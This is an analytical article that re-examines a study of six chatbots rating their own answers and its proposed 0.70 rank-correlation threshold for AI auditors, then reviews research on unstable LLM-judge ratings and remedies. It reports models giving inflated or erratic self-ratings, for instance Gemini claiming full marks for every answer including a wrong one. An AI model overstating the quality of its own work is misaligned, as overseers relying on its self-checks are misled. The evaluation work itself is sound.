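Based on their test of six chatbots, Pandit and colleagues proposed choosing auditors whose self-ratings have a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with their actual scores. Their published totals show that some of the models' self-ratings were very unstable, but also that three of the six correlations can't be right unless the models rated their answers on an unusual scale.

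### The test and its verdicts

Each of the ten problems combined at least two fields. Topics included keeping vaccines cold, lake pollution, insecticide resistance, mammography and birds flying in formation. The researchers gave the problems to the models through ordinary iPhone apps at default settings and told them to give final answers without their reasoning. Each model also scored its own work.

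An answer earned 1 if it met all four criteria for its problem, 0.5 if it had the right general idea but lacked the decisive detail, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. For example, one problem asked how a patient at rest can survive a 70% narrowing of a coronary artery. Full marks required naming autoregulation, the heart's own adjustment of its blood flow, as the main mechanism. A second marker scored all 180 answers without seeing the first marker's scores. The two markers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81, and settled ten differences by discussion. The published totals by problem and by model agree, at 142.5 out of 180.

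For each model, the researchers then calculated Spearman's coefficient between claimed and actual scores over all 30 answers.

| Model | Average accuracy | Spearman's coefficient | Researchers' description of the self-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.7% | 0.903 | Calibrated, slightly too high |
| Gemini | 83.3% | 0.703 | Consistently too high |
| Grok | 78.3% | 0.626 | Extremely low in every run |
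| ChatGPT | 76.7% | 0.400 | Too high in some runs, too low in others |
| Perplexity | 70.0% | 0.346 | Collapse after the first run |
| DeepSeek | 75.0% | 0.331 | Incoherent from run to run |

In their proposed system, one model writes an answer, an auditor checks it, an "adversary" looks for counterexamples, and a fourth model writes the final version. By their standard, only Claude and Gemini qualify as auditors, and Gemini only if the user allows for its inflated ratings. They reject Grok because it would turn down good work. Their main objection to the other three is inconsistency. They argue that Perplexity's instability would make it an unreliable auditor even if its answers improved.

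### What the models claimed

The paper gives the offset for each run, in total points, but not the claimed totals themselves. Adding each offset to the actual total recovers them:

| Model | Actual totals, runs 1 to 3 | Claimed totals, runs 1 to 3 | Average size of the offset | Average change in the offset between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9, 9, 9.5 | 9, 9.5, 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT | 8, 8, 7 | 10, 6, 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
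| Gemini | 7.5, 9, 8.5 | 10, 10, 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Grok | 8, 8, 7.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 | 8, 4, 10 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Perplexity | 7, 7, 7 | 8, 1, 1 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

Because this test used re-answering, the last column shows how stable the ratings were. It supports the researchers' view of DeepSeek and Perplexity even without a correlation. DeepSeek scored 7.5 in every run, but its claimed total was 8, then 4, then 10. A user who accepted any set of answers with a claimed total of at least 7 would have accepted DeepSeek's work in runs 1 and 3 and rejected equally good work in run 2.

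ChatGPT was also unstable. Its claimed total fell from 10 to 6 between the first two runs, although its actual score was 8 in both. Gemini's claims stayed the same, and its offset changed only because its actual score did.

Claude's claims were the closest, never more than half a point out, but a dummy predictor that always predicted Claude's average total of 9.17 would have been slightly closer, with an average error of 0.2 points. For each of the other five models, a dummy that predicted that model's average would have beaten its claims by a wider margin. This comparison favours the dummy, which is given the average in advance. It also covers only totals, and Claude's claims may still have helped to show which answers were weak. But the totals alone give no reason to prefer any model's claims to its past record.

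### Correlations that do not fit the claims

The claimed totals also limit what the correlations could have been. The following calculations assume that each answer's claimed mark is between 0 and 1, the range the markers used, and that a model's claimed total is the sum of these marks.

On that assumption, Gemini must have claimed full marks for all 30 answers to reach 10 out of 10 in every run. Its claims never varied, so its coefficient is undefined, but the published value is 0.703.

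Grok gave itself no points in runs 1 and 3 and a total of one point in run 2. The markers gave full marks to 17 of its 30 answers and half marks to the other 13. With these scores, its coefficient can be at most 0.44, below the published value of 0.626. Reaching 0.44 would require Grok's one point to be spread evenly over the six answers that earned full marks in run 2. If Grok scored itself in steps of half a mark, as the markers did, the maximum is 0.23.

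Claude's published coefficient, 0.903, is also too high, though by much less. In run 3, Claude claimed full marks for every answer, including one that earned only half, which limits its coefficient to about 0.88. The published values for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Perplexity are possible given their claimed totals, so this check can't show whether they are right.

The most likely explanation is the short formula for Spearman's coefficient, which is wrong when there are many ties. Suppose Grok claimed one full mark, for an answer that deserved it, and zero for the other 29. Ranking from the bottom, the 13 half-mark answers share rank 7 and the 17 full-mark answers share rank 22. Among the claims, the 29 zeros share rank 15 and the single 1 has rank 30. The squared differences are:

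- 13 half-mark answers with a claim of 0: 13 × (7 − 15)² = 832
- 16 full-mark answers with a claim of 0: 16 × (22 − 15)² = 784
- 1 full-mark answer with a claim of 1: (22 − 30)² = 64

The squared rank differences add up to 1,680, so the short formula gives 1 − 6 × 1,680 / (30 × 899) = 0.626, exactly the published figure. The full method gives 0.16 for the same claims. If Grok had claimed zero for every answer, the short formula would have given 0.63, so the published value contains almost no information about Grok's judgement.

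| Model | Published coefficient | Highest possible value, full method | Short formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.903 | 0.88 | 0.907 |
| Gemini | 0.703 | Undefined | 0.681 |
| Grok | 0.626 | 0.44 | 0.626 |

(The short-formula value for Claude assumes that it claimed half a mark for three answers, all of which earned half a mark.)

The match for Gemini is close. It would be exact, at 0.703, if one of the eight answers that earned half a mark had earned a full mark. That is plausible, because the marks seem to have changed between versions of the study. *Measuring What AI Models Know and Whether They Know What They Don't*, another preprint, evidently describes the same test, with the same six models, ten subjects and published offsets. But the lowest average score in its abstract is 7.17 out of 10, compared with 7.0 in the main paper. The difference in answer quality between models is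 statistically significant in the main paper (p = 0.026) but not in the other preprint (p = 0.13).

The short formula would also explain why Gemini and Grok came second and third, although their claims hardly varied.

This explanation isn't certain. Pandit and colleagues report using SciPy, a software library whose standard Spearman function allows for ties. The limits also wouldn't apply if the models could claim more than 1 or less than 0 for an answer, or if they stated a total separately from their individual claims. The paper's supplement contains the individual claims, so anyone who has the supplement can recalculate all six coefficients directly.

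If the assumption holds, the totals also show how some of these models would have audited their own work. Models claimed full marks for all ten answers in six of the 18 runs, and zero for all ten in two others. With a fixed pass mark, they would have accepted every answer in those six runs and rejected every answer in those two. Gemini, which the researchers considered qualified, would have accepted all 30 of its answers, although nine had not earned full marks, including one that was completely wrong.

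### Where the threshold came from

Even if all six coefficients were correct, they would only weakly support a minimum of 0.70. Pandit and colleagues chose that value by looking at the same six results, and they acknowledge that it needs testing on new data. They describe a natural break that separates Claude and Gemini from the other four models. In descending order, the coefficients are 0.903, 0.703, 0.626, 0.400, 0.346 and 0.331. The break between 0.703 and 0.626 is 0.077 wide, less than half the width of the gap above it (0.200) or below it (0.226).

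A threshold placed in the widest gap would therefore have fallen between 0.400 and 0.626 and qualified Grok, which gave itself almost no credit for work that earned nearly 8 out of 10. A threshold in the next widest gap would have qualified only Claude. Gemini passed by 0.003, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty of any coefficient based on ten problems.

The choice of problems also makes 0.70 easier to reach than it sounds. On four of the ten problems, every model earned full marks in every run, and on each of three others, 15 of the 18 answers earned exactly half. The marks therefore depended mostly on the problem. Predicting full marks on the five easiest problems and half marks on the other five, for every model in every run, would give a coefficient of about 0.75 with the 180 actual marks, calculated by the full method. Making exactly those predictions requires knowing the results,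 but a model that could judge well which problems were hard could have come close enough to pass the threshold without examining its answers.

Some of the marking criteria were also hard to foresee. The lake problem required the answer to name the Secchi disk, a device for measuring water clarity, as an early warning of pollution. The bird problem required a particular finding from a 2014 study of ibises. A model that explained the science correctly but left out such a detail earned half marks. If the model had not seen the criteria, claiming full marks was a reasonable mistake and is weak evidence about its ability to find errors in its reasoning.

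It is unclear whether the models had the correct answers when they rated themselves. The main paper doesn't mention showing them, but according to the abstract of *Measuring What AI Models Know and Whether They Know What They Don't*, the models judged their work "against disclosed ground truth". If they had the answers, the test measured how well they could mark their work with an answer key. That is easier than an auditor's usual task, because someone who already has the correct answers has little need for an auditor. Having the answers would also make the results for Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity look worse.

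The instability could have more than one cause. Pandit and colleagues could not fix the model version or the temperature in the apps, and they say they can't rule out updates between runs. They list two versions each for Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. *Online Appendix 1* (2026), which accompanies an earlier study by the same researchers, reports that the Grok and DeepSeek apps changed version during that study's testing. A version change might therefore explain part of DeepSeek's swing from 8 to 4 to 10. It is a less obvious explanation for Perplexity, for which they list only one version. Whatever the cause, the ratings were unstable for someone using these apps at the time, but the results don't show that the underlying models would be equally unstable under controlled conditions.

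### The companion studies

No model acted as an auditor in this test. Pandit and colleagues expect an auditor with a higher coefficient to be more useful, and one whose ratings are biased or change between runs to be less useful. They don't measure any of these effects in this test or in their two companion studies.

In the earlier study, *Architectural Phase Transition Governs AI Reliability Beyond the Single-Agent Ceiling* (2026), models did act as auditors, on 90 problems in mathematics, logic and related subjects. The six models' average accuracy rose from 93.0% when they simply answered the problems to 98.7% when each model played all four roles in turn, including auditing its own answers. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the auditing, because the adversary and the final writer could also correct mistakes. The researchers also didn't calculate a self-rating coefficient for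 any model, so they couldn't compare coefficients with success as an auditor.

The researchers then gave the roles to different models, and the combined system got all 90 problems right. The auditor was DeepSeek, which later had the lowest coefficient of the six. A model can therefore fail the threshold on one type of problem and still be part of a successful system on another. This doesn't prove the threshold wrong, because DeepSeek may judge mathematics better than questions that combine several sciences. The perfect score is also weak evidence that DeepSeek was a good choice, because the researchers assigned the roles after seeing how the models did on the same 90 problems, and Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek had each already scored 100% when playing all four roles alone.

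The published record of that study is hard to check because the appendix lists several problems without the information needed to solve them. One is to find the shortest path between two points in a weighted graph, but the graph is missing, yet five of the six models gave the listed answer, 7. The appendix presumably shortens these problems, so anyone repeating the study would need the full wording.

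Pandit and colleagues wrote that their third study would test whether a coefficient of 0.70 predicts better results from the four-role system. That study, *Calibration Inversion and Data-Freshness Govern AI Reliability in Indeterminate Domains* (2026), doesn't include the test. Instead, the researchers had single models calculate financial measures and forecast things such as share prices, temperatures and the price of gold. The study still repeats the threshold as a requirement, and adds that users should measure the coefficient on the kind of work the auditor will check.

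The forecasts also show how well the models estimate their own uncertainty. For each forecast, the model gave a range with a stated 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Model | Coefficient in the ten-problem test | Ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.903 | 84% |
| Gemini | 0.703 | 30% |
| Grok | 0.626 | 77% |
| ChatGPT | 0.400 | 83% |
| Perplexity | 0.346 | 29% |
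| DeepSeek | 0.331 | 31% |

Gemini's central forecasts were the most accurate, with an average error of 5.3%, but its ranges were far too narrow. For the S&P 500, its ranges averaged 98 points wide, compared with 356 for Claude and about 500 for a realistic range. Gemini had passed the threshold, yet ChatGPT and Grok did much better despite failing it.

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.49, which could easily arise by chance with only six models. Judging the uncertainty of a forecast is also a different skill from checking a finished answer, so the comparison can't show whether the threshold works for auditors. It does show that a model could pass the threshold and still have poor self-knowledge on another task. The models may also have differed between studies, since the researchers describe the six as identical across all three but list Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the first two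 and Sonnet 4.6 in the third.

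## Finding the causes of instability and reducing it

To find out why self-ratings change between runs, a tester can rescore the same stored answers, changing one condition at a time. Pandit and colleagues could not do this with their phone apps.

| Possible cause | Test on the same stored answers | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Repeat the ratings at the usual temperature, then at 0 | Average several ratings, or take a majority vote | One request for each extra rating |
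| Hosting | Send identical requests at temperature 0 | Average, or run an open-weight model on a lightly loaded server | Extra requests, or hardware and upkeep |
| Wording | Use two or more equivalent prompts and repeat each | Keep to one prompt, or report each prompt separately | Nothing, or a full set of ratings for each prompt |
| Model replacement | Rescore a fixed set of reference answers on a schedule | Repeat the main test after each update | A few dozen requests per check, plus new marking after an update |

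Nearly all the evidence on these causes comes from models rating work that is not their own. The same causes should affect self-ratings, because a model produces both kinds of rating in the same way, but the effects may be larger or smaller.

### Random sampling

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a number. It gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice is. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, give the formula:

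probability of a token = e^(its score / temperature) / sum of e^(score / temperature) over all tokens

Suppose only "7" and "8" are plausible ratings and the score for "7" is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the model will answer 7 about 73% of the time and 8 about 27% of the time. At 0.5, the split is 88% to 12%. At 0, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the rating should always be 7.

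Repeating the ratings at both settings shows how much of the instability comes from sampling. Sunkavalli (2026) did this in a preregistered study, *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, at least three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Eleven of them also scored 125 essays repeatedly at temperature 0. The chosen temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Sunkavalli planned this comparison for six judges and added the other five after registration. Each judge's average score differed by no more than 9 points between the two settings, so temperature had almost no effect on offset.

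#### Averaging ratings

The tester can keep the usual temperature and average several ratings of each answer. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.83 if a single rating has a reliability of 0.5:

5 × 0.5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.83

Rearranging the formula gives the number of ratings needed to reach a target:

ratings needed = target × (1 − single reliability) / (single reliability × (1 − target))

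| Reliability of one rating | Ratings needed for 0.80 | Ratings needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 |

In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single score, and the other three needed two. A tester should therefore measure the reliability of one rating before collecting more.

The formula assumes that the ratings vary independently. Five ratings collected within an hour may all be too low for the same reason, as in run 2 of the small example, and then their average will be too low as well. If the ratings come from different runs on different days, such shifts can cancel out.

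#### Taking a vote

For accept-or-reject verdicts, the equivalent remedy is a majority vote. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The average flip rate was 13.6%, and one question reached 56%, which was possible because a tie was a third verdict. Yagubyan then drew smaller sets of votes at random from the 50. A single vote matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of cases. It took a majority of about 3 votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%.

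If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, the majority of three votes would match the model's more common verdict about 95% of the time. More votes are needed in practice because about half the questions produced 90% of the flips. On these 15 questions, which had an average flip rate of 23.6%, it took 15 votes to reach a 90% match, and 50 votes were too few for 95%. Adding votes improves the match slowly when the model's verdicts are almost evenly split. If it gives one verdict 55% of the time, the majority of 11 votes will be that verdict only 63% of the time.

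A tester can save money by starting with five to ten votes per answer and adding more only where those votes are split. The tester has to fix the rule for adding votes in advance and count every vote, because asking again until the verdicts agree would make any model look stable.

Yagubyan's flip rates are probably higher than a typical auditor's would be, because the pairs of responses were deliberately close in quality. The study presented the two responses in random order, so some flips may reflect a preference for whichever response came first. Matching the 50-vote verdict is evidence only of stability, because that verdict may be wrong.

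#### Switching sampling off

Setting the temperature to 0 requires no extra computation and usually makes ratings steadier. In Yagubyan's test, it cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But it can discard useful information. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of rating one answer 7 and a 45% chance of rating it 8, while for a second answer the chances are 95% and 5%. At temperature 0, both answers get a 7 every time. Averaging many sampled ratings would give about 7.45 and 7.05, which preserves the small difference between the two answers.

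A judge's average rating often agrees with people's judgements. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average over a judge's possible ratings worked better than its single most likely rating in every type of evaluation they tried. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that averages of sampled ratings correlated better with human scores than ratings produced without sampling.

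Two other studies found that temperature hardly mattered. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge AI agents' use of software tools, Qwen3-32B's alignment score varied by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found little change in agreement with people between 0.1 and 1. These results are compatible with the others if the benefit comes from averaging ratings rather than from the higher temperature itself, since a single sampled rating has the added noise but isn't averaged.

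When the provider reveals the probabilities of the possible ratings, the tester can calculate the average rating from one request. Otherwise, the tester has to repeat the request and average the ratings. Wang and colleagues also found that asking a judge to reason before rating could concentrate nearly all the probability on one rating, which often made the results worse. To choose between a single rating at temperature 0 and an average for a particular model, the tester can run a pilot on answers with known scores. The tester can rate each answer once at temperature 0 and five times at the usual setting, then check whether the single ratings or the averages follow the known scores more closely.

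### Hosting

Identical requests can get different ratings even at temperature 0. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Providers process requests from many users together, in batches. The size of the batch affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Batch size varies with the number of people using the service, and Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison, calls this variation the primary reason nearly all hosted models give varying replies. The rounding differences are tiny, but they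 can decide between "7" and "8" when the two are almost equally likely. If the model reasons before giving its rating, one changed word early on can also lead to a different line of argument.

Atil and colleagues measured the effect in February 2025 with five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. They ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature 0. Accuracy on some sets differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. When they ran the smaller Llama 3 model on their own hardware, without the usual techniques for speeding it up, it gave the same replies every time.

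Longer replies also varied more, and Atil and colleagues suggest limiting their length. Asking for a short reply is sensible, but a strict limit can leave some replies without a usable rating. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) allowed seven models only 12 tokens per rating. Of the 6,784 replies, 13.7% contained no usable rating, and nearly all of these had reached the limit. Two further models reasoned before answering, and almost all their replies were empty.

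#### Two stability tests that failed

Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to test whether a model can predict from a partly finished solution whether the final answer will be right. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* reports that they did not get to test this, because the model's judgements failed both stability requirements they had set in advance.

In the first experiment, a Qwen model estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. The researchers repeated some of these requests in the same session, at temperature 0, and compared how the estimates ranked the four solutions each time. The median Spearman coefficient was 0.40, below the required minimum of 0.90, even though the median change in the estimates was only 0.007.

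The order of the four solutions was unstable because, for about 84% of the problems, they were either all right or all wrong. The model gave many of them almost identical probabilities, so even a small change could reorder them.

In the second experiment, the model ranked ten solutions in a single reply. Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of these requests, byte for byte, at least 24 hours later. They required 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78% did. Exact matching is a strict standard for a list of ten. The same solution came first in 95 of the 100 repeats, and 98.6% of all pairs stayed in the same order. Half of the changed rankings differed only by a single swap of adjacent solutions.

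At first, Zhu and Zhang suspected that the service had changed overnight. They tested this by sending the same 100 requests in ten rounds over two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between rounds on the same day and 80.0% between rounds on different days, so the extra day made no real difference. Five further days gave a similar result, although one was noticeably less stable than the others. They could not have predicted this from anything they recorded.

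They then tried four providers and their own server, which ran an open-weight model with software designed to make results independent of batch size.

| Where the model ran | Rankings that matched exactly |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.9% |
| OpenAI | 85.0% |
| Qwen | 77.5% |
| Mistral | 74.0% |
| Own server, no other requests | 98.7% |
| Own server, eight other streams of requests | 89.3% |

The models differed too, so the table doesn't show which provider is best. It also leaves out malformed replies, and counting these as disagreements lowers the figures for the researchers' own server to 92.8% and 83.0%. No provider came close to 99% agreement. On the researchers' own server, disagreement rose more than eightfold under load, despite the special software. Load alone can therefore cause as much instability as the providers showed, though the experiment can't show that it was the cause there.

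The version labels that some providers attach to each reply didn't help explain the instability either. About 12% of DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its label stayed the same. OpenAI's label took 19 different values in one day, but replies with the same label agreed no better than replies with different ones.

Running a model on a private server to reduce instability requires an open-weight model and a machine with spare capacity, and the tester still has to check stability under realistic load. For most audits, averaging results over repeated runs is cheaper.

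#### Running a pilot before fixing a threshold

Averaging would have made the results stable only in the second experiment. Zhu and Zhang simulated combining several rankings of the same ten solutions by average position. Two combined rankings would be identical 94% of the time if each were built from three requests, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine.

A simulation for the first experiment replaced each probability estimate with up to 500 yes-or-no verdicts, which would have taken 748,000 requests. The median coefficient rose only to 0.57, and none of the 500 simulated tests met the 0.90 requirement. Averaging reduces noise but can't meaningfully rank equally good answers.

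Zhu and Zhang conclude that, before setting any threshold, testers should run a pilot to measure how much repeated ratings vary and how far apart the answers are. Testers can then simulate the planned test. A good threshold would pass a sound model at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10% of the time. Zhu and Zhang had made nearly 53,000 requests, but about 1,000 would have shown that neither of their requirements could be met.

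In the earlier plan, rating each of the 30 pilot answers five times would take 150 requests. If repeated ratings of the same answer typically differ by two points, while most answers' averages lie within one point of each other, the ratings have no realistic chance of meeting a requirement of 0.90 for the order. The tester then needs answers that differ more in quality or a requirement that better fits the purpose. For example, an auditor with a pass mark needs to reach the same verdicts each time, but it doesn't need to put the 30 answers in exactly the same order.

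### Wording

A model can repeat its ratings almost perfectly under one prompt and still rate the same answers quite differently under another, as Tian's study shows. The seven models in the study rated "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as creativity and trustworthiness, in four wordings and two languages, repeating each rating five or eight times. The median ICC for a single rating was 0.93.

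Tian then calculated how much higher or lower each model rated the AI system than the human on each quality, and correlated these differences across conditions:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Even-numbered and odd-numbered repeats | 0.98 |
| Different wordings | 0.53 on average |
| English and Chinese | 0.56 |

Someone who repeated only one prompt would have concluded that the models' opinions were very stable. The prompts asked for opinions about people and machines, which have no correct answer, so wording may matter less when models rate work that can be checked.

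The results for self-ratings are worse, though they come from small models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models expressed confidence in three formats: a rating from 0 to 100, a choice of five phrases from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass. The researchers had preregistered a minimum correlation of 0.60 between formats, but all three pairs fell below it. The correlation was 0.126 between ratings and phrases, −0.069 between ratings and decisions, and 0.247 between phrases and decisions.

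Part of the problem was that the models rated 87% of their answers at 90 or more, which left little variation for a rank correlation to measure. But even when a model rated its confidence at 90 or more, it chose to pass 27% of the time. The formats also differ in more than wording, because the decision to pass depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Newer models may be steadier, judging by the high ICCs between the two versions of Bhattacharyya and colleagues' questionnaire.

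Very small changes in a model's estimates can reorder answers that are close in quality. In an early version of Zhu and Zhang's experiment, the model answered "A" or "B", one of which meant "correct". When the researchers swapped the meanings, the estimated probabilities changed by a median of only 0.02, but the order of the four solutions tended to reverse, with a median coefficient of −0.63. They later asked every question both ways and averaged the results, which cancelled most of the bias but doubled the number of requests.

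To test for wording effects, the tester can write two or three prompts that mean the same thing and run each at least twice on the same answers. Ordinary noise also lowers the correlation between prompts, so the tester has to correct for it with the attenuation formula. If each prompt has a reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.75 between prompts is corrected to 0.75/0.8, or 0.94, which means the wording makes little difference. A correlation of 0.40 is corrected to 0.50, which means the two prompts measure substantially different things.

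Without this correction, it is easy to mistake noise for a wording effect. Yagubyan found that a second, equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. With only 20 votes per prompt, some of those changes could have happened by chance on questions where the judge was almost evenly split.

The easiest remedy is to choose one prompt and never change it. The results then apply only to that prompt, so choosing a good one in the pilot matters. In the *AgentJudgeBench* tests that supplied the correct answer, a structured prompt with a rubric for each criterion raised Qwen3-32B's alignment score by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points over a free-form prompt.

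Any correction for offset also applies only to the prompt used to estimate it. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese scoring instructions, the judges' order from lenient to severe stayed nearly the same, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89. For the English essays in the same study, the correlation was only 0.56.

If several people will write their own prompts, the tester should measure several prompts and report the results for each separately, because an average can hide a bad prompt. For 300 answers, two extra prompts with two rating runs each would add 1,200 requests but no extra marking.

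### Model replacement

A provider's update can change the ratings overnight, and the change can be large. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays:

| Older and newer model | Change in average score, on a scale of 0 to 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
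| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The direction of one update's shift did not predict the direction of the next, even within the Sonnet family. The judges' correlations with the human scores were all similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone who monitored only the correlation could easily have missed these shifts. An auditor with a fixed pass mark would suddenly have accepted or rejected many more answers.

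#### Reference answers

To detect such changes, the tester can keep a fixed set of answers, rescore them every week or month and compare the ratings. Because the answers are the same each time, even a small set can reveal a shift. The standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of answers. If the changes in essay ratings have a standard deviation of 70 points, the standard error with 20 essays is 70/√20, or about 16 points. An average shift of 133 points would then be clear, but one of 19 could easily be chance. With 100 essays the standard error falls to 7 points, and even a 19-point shift is unlikely to be chance.

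Sunkavalli's simulations agree with this estimate. Scoring 20 essays three times with each version was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift took about 100 essays. The tester should therefore choose the number of reference answers based on the smallest shift that would matter. Some of those answers should be near the pass mark, where a shift changes the most verdicts.

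Reference answers can show that a model's ratings have changed, but not how well the new model evaluates itself. The old model wrote those answers, so the new model is rating another model's work. After an update, the tester needs to collect answers from the new model, mark them and repeat the main test. This is the expensive part, because people may have to do the marking.

A newer or larger model is not necessarily a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 as judges. The second-smallest Qwen3 model did clearly better than the smallest on two sets of questions, but no other step up in size and no new MiniMax release brought a statistically reliable improvement. On one set, the largest Qwen3 model agreed with human verdicts 76.9% of the time and the smallest 77.9%.

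#### When the old model disappears

Sometimes the tester can't go back to the old model. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the model had scored the English essays. The service that Tian used retired all seven models between mid-July and late August 2026, within about two months of the first ratings.

Tian could continue because the models had open weights, so anyone could download and run them. In September, the same models running on a different system gave average differences for the eight qualities that correlated at 0.98 with the earlier ones. Averages like these can therefore be reproduced on a different system, although Zhu and Zhang's results suggest that individual ratings would have varied more. A provider can't replace a model that the tester has downloaded, but the tester has to run it and give up stronger models that are available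 only through a provider.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The average of many ratings approaches the model's long-run average rating. If that long-run average is wrong, averaging more ratings makes the error more consistent but does not correct it.

A constant offset is the easier error to fix. In Sunkavalli's study, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below them, and more repeats would not have changed that. To correct the offset, people can mark some of the answers, calculate the average difference and subtract it from later ratings. With ten marked essays, this reduced the judges' typical error on other essays from 191 points to 167. With 100, the error fell only to 160, because most of what remained came from disagreement with the human scores about particular essays.

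The same correction may not suit answers of every quality. Compared with human markers, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones in two of the four sets of English essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A tester with enough marked answers should therefore calculate the offset separately for low, middle and high ratings before subtracting a single figure from all of them.

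Shared error is harder to deal with. The model makes the same mistake about the same answer every time, so extra votes add almost no information. Yang and colleagues measured this by having each judge vote several times on the same items and calculating the correlation between its errors. A correlation of 0 would mean that the votes were wrong independently, and 1 would mean that they were always right or wrong together. On one set of difficult comparisons, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3.

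Correlations of this size remove most of the benefit of voting. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes would be right 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use predicts that the majority would be right only about 81% of the time. The model's predictions were within 2 percentage points of the accuracy they observed, while predictions that assumed independence were typically 8 or 9 points off. Groups of different language models also did worse than independent errors would imply, so adding a second one to the vote may not solve the problem.

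The two judges Tiwari tested are an extreme case because their repeat scores were nearly identical but agreed poorly with people. Tiwari checked whether the judges were simply reacting to response length, but controlling for length made little difference to the correlations.

Shared errors can also be confined to one kind of mistake. Zhu and Zhang tested this by mixing correct solutions with solutions containing planted arithmetic errors of known type and size. The model usually ranked the correct solution higher, but larger errors were not reliably easier to detect. For one group of large off-by-one errors, it ranked the correct solution higher in only a third of 36 comparisons, worse than guessing.

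Self-evaluation is especially prone to consistent errors, because the misunderstanding that led to a wrong answer can also lead the model to approve it in every run. Repeated ratings can't reveal such an error, so the tester has to compare the ratings with the actual scores separately for each common type of mistake. The types the model misses need another check, such as a calculator for arithmetic.

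## Deciding whether the model can serve as an auditor

Overall accuracy is a poor test of an auditor. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and approves everything it writes gives the right verdict 95% of the time, yet it never catches an error. The tester therefore needs two rates, both of which are zero for this model: error detection (the share of wrong answers that the auditor rejects) and the false rejection rate (the share of right answers that it rejects).

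*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen models, now old, as judges of comments that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had checked the comments from six of the models that wrote them. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with exactly these rates would agree with the experts 91% of the time, slightly less than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also rejected more valid ones. Its overall agreement would be only about 82%, so anyone choosing a judge by accuracy would have passed it over.

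### What instability costs

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong, and rejects 70% of the wrong ones on the first check, missing 30. Whether further checks would catch those 30 depends on why the auditor missed them.

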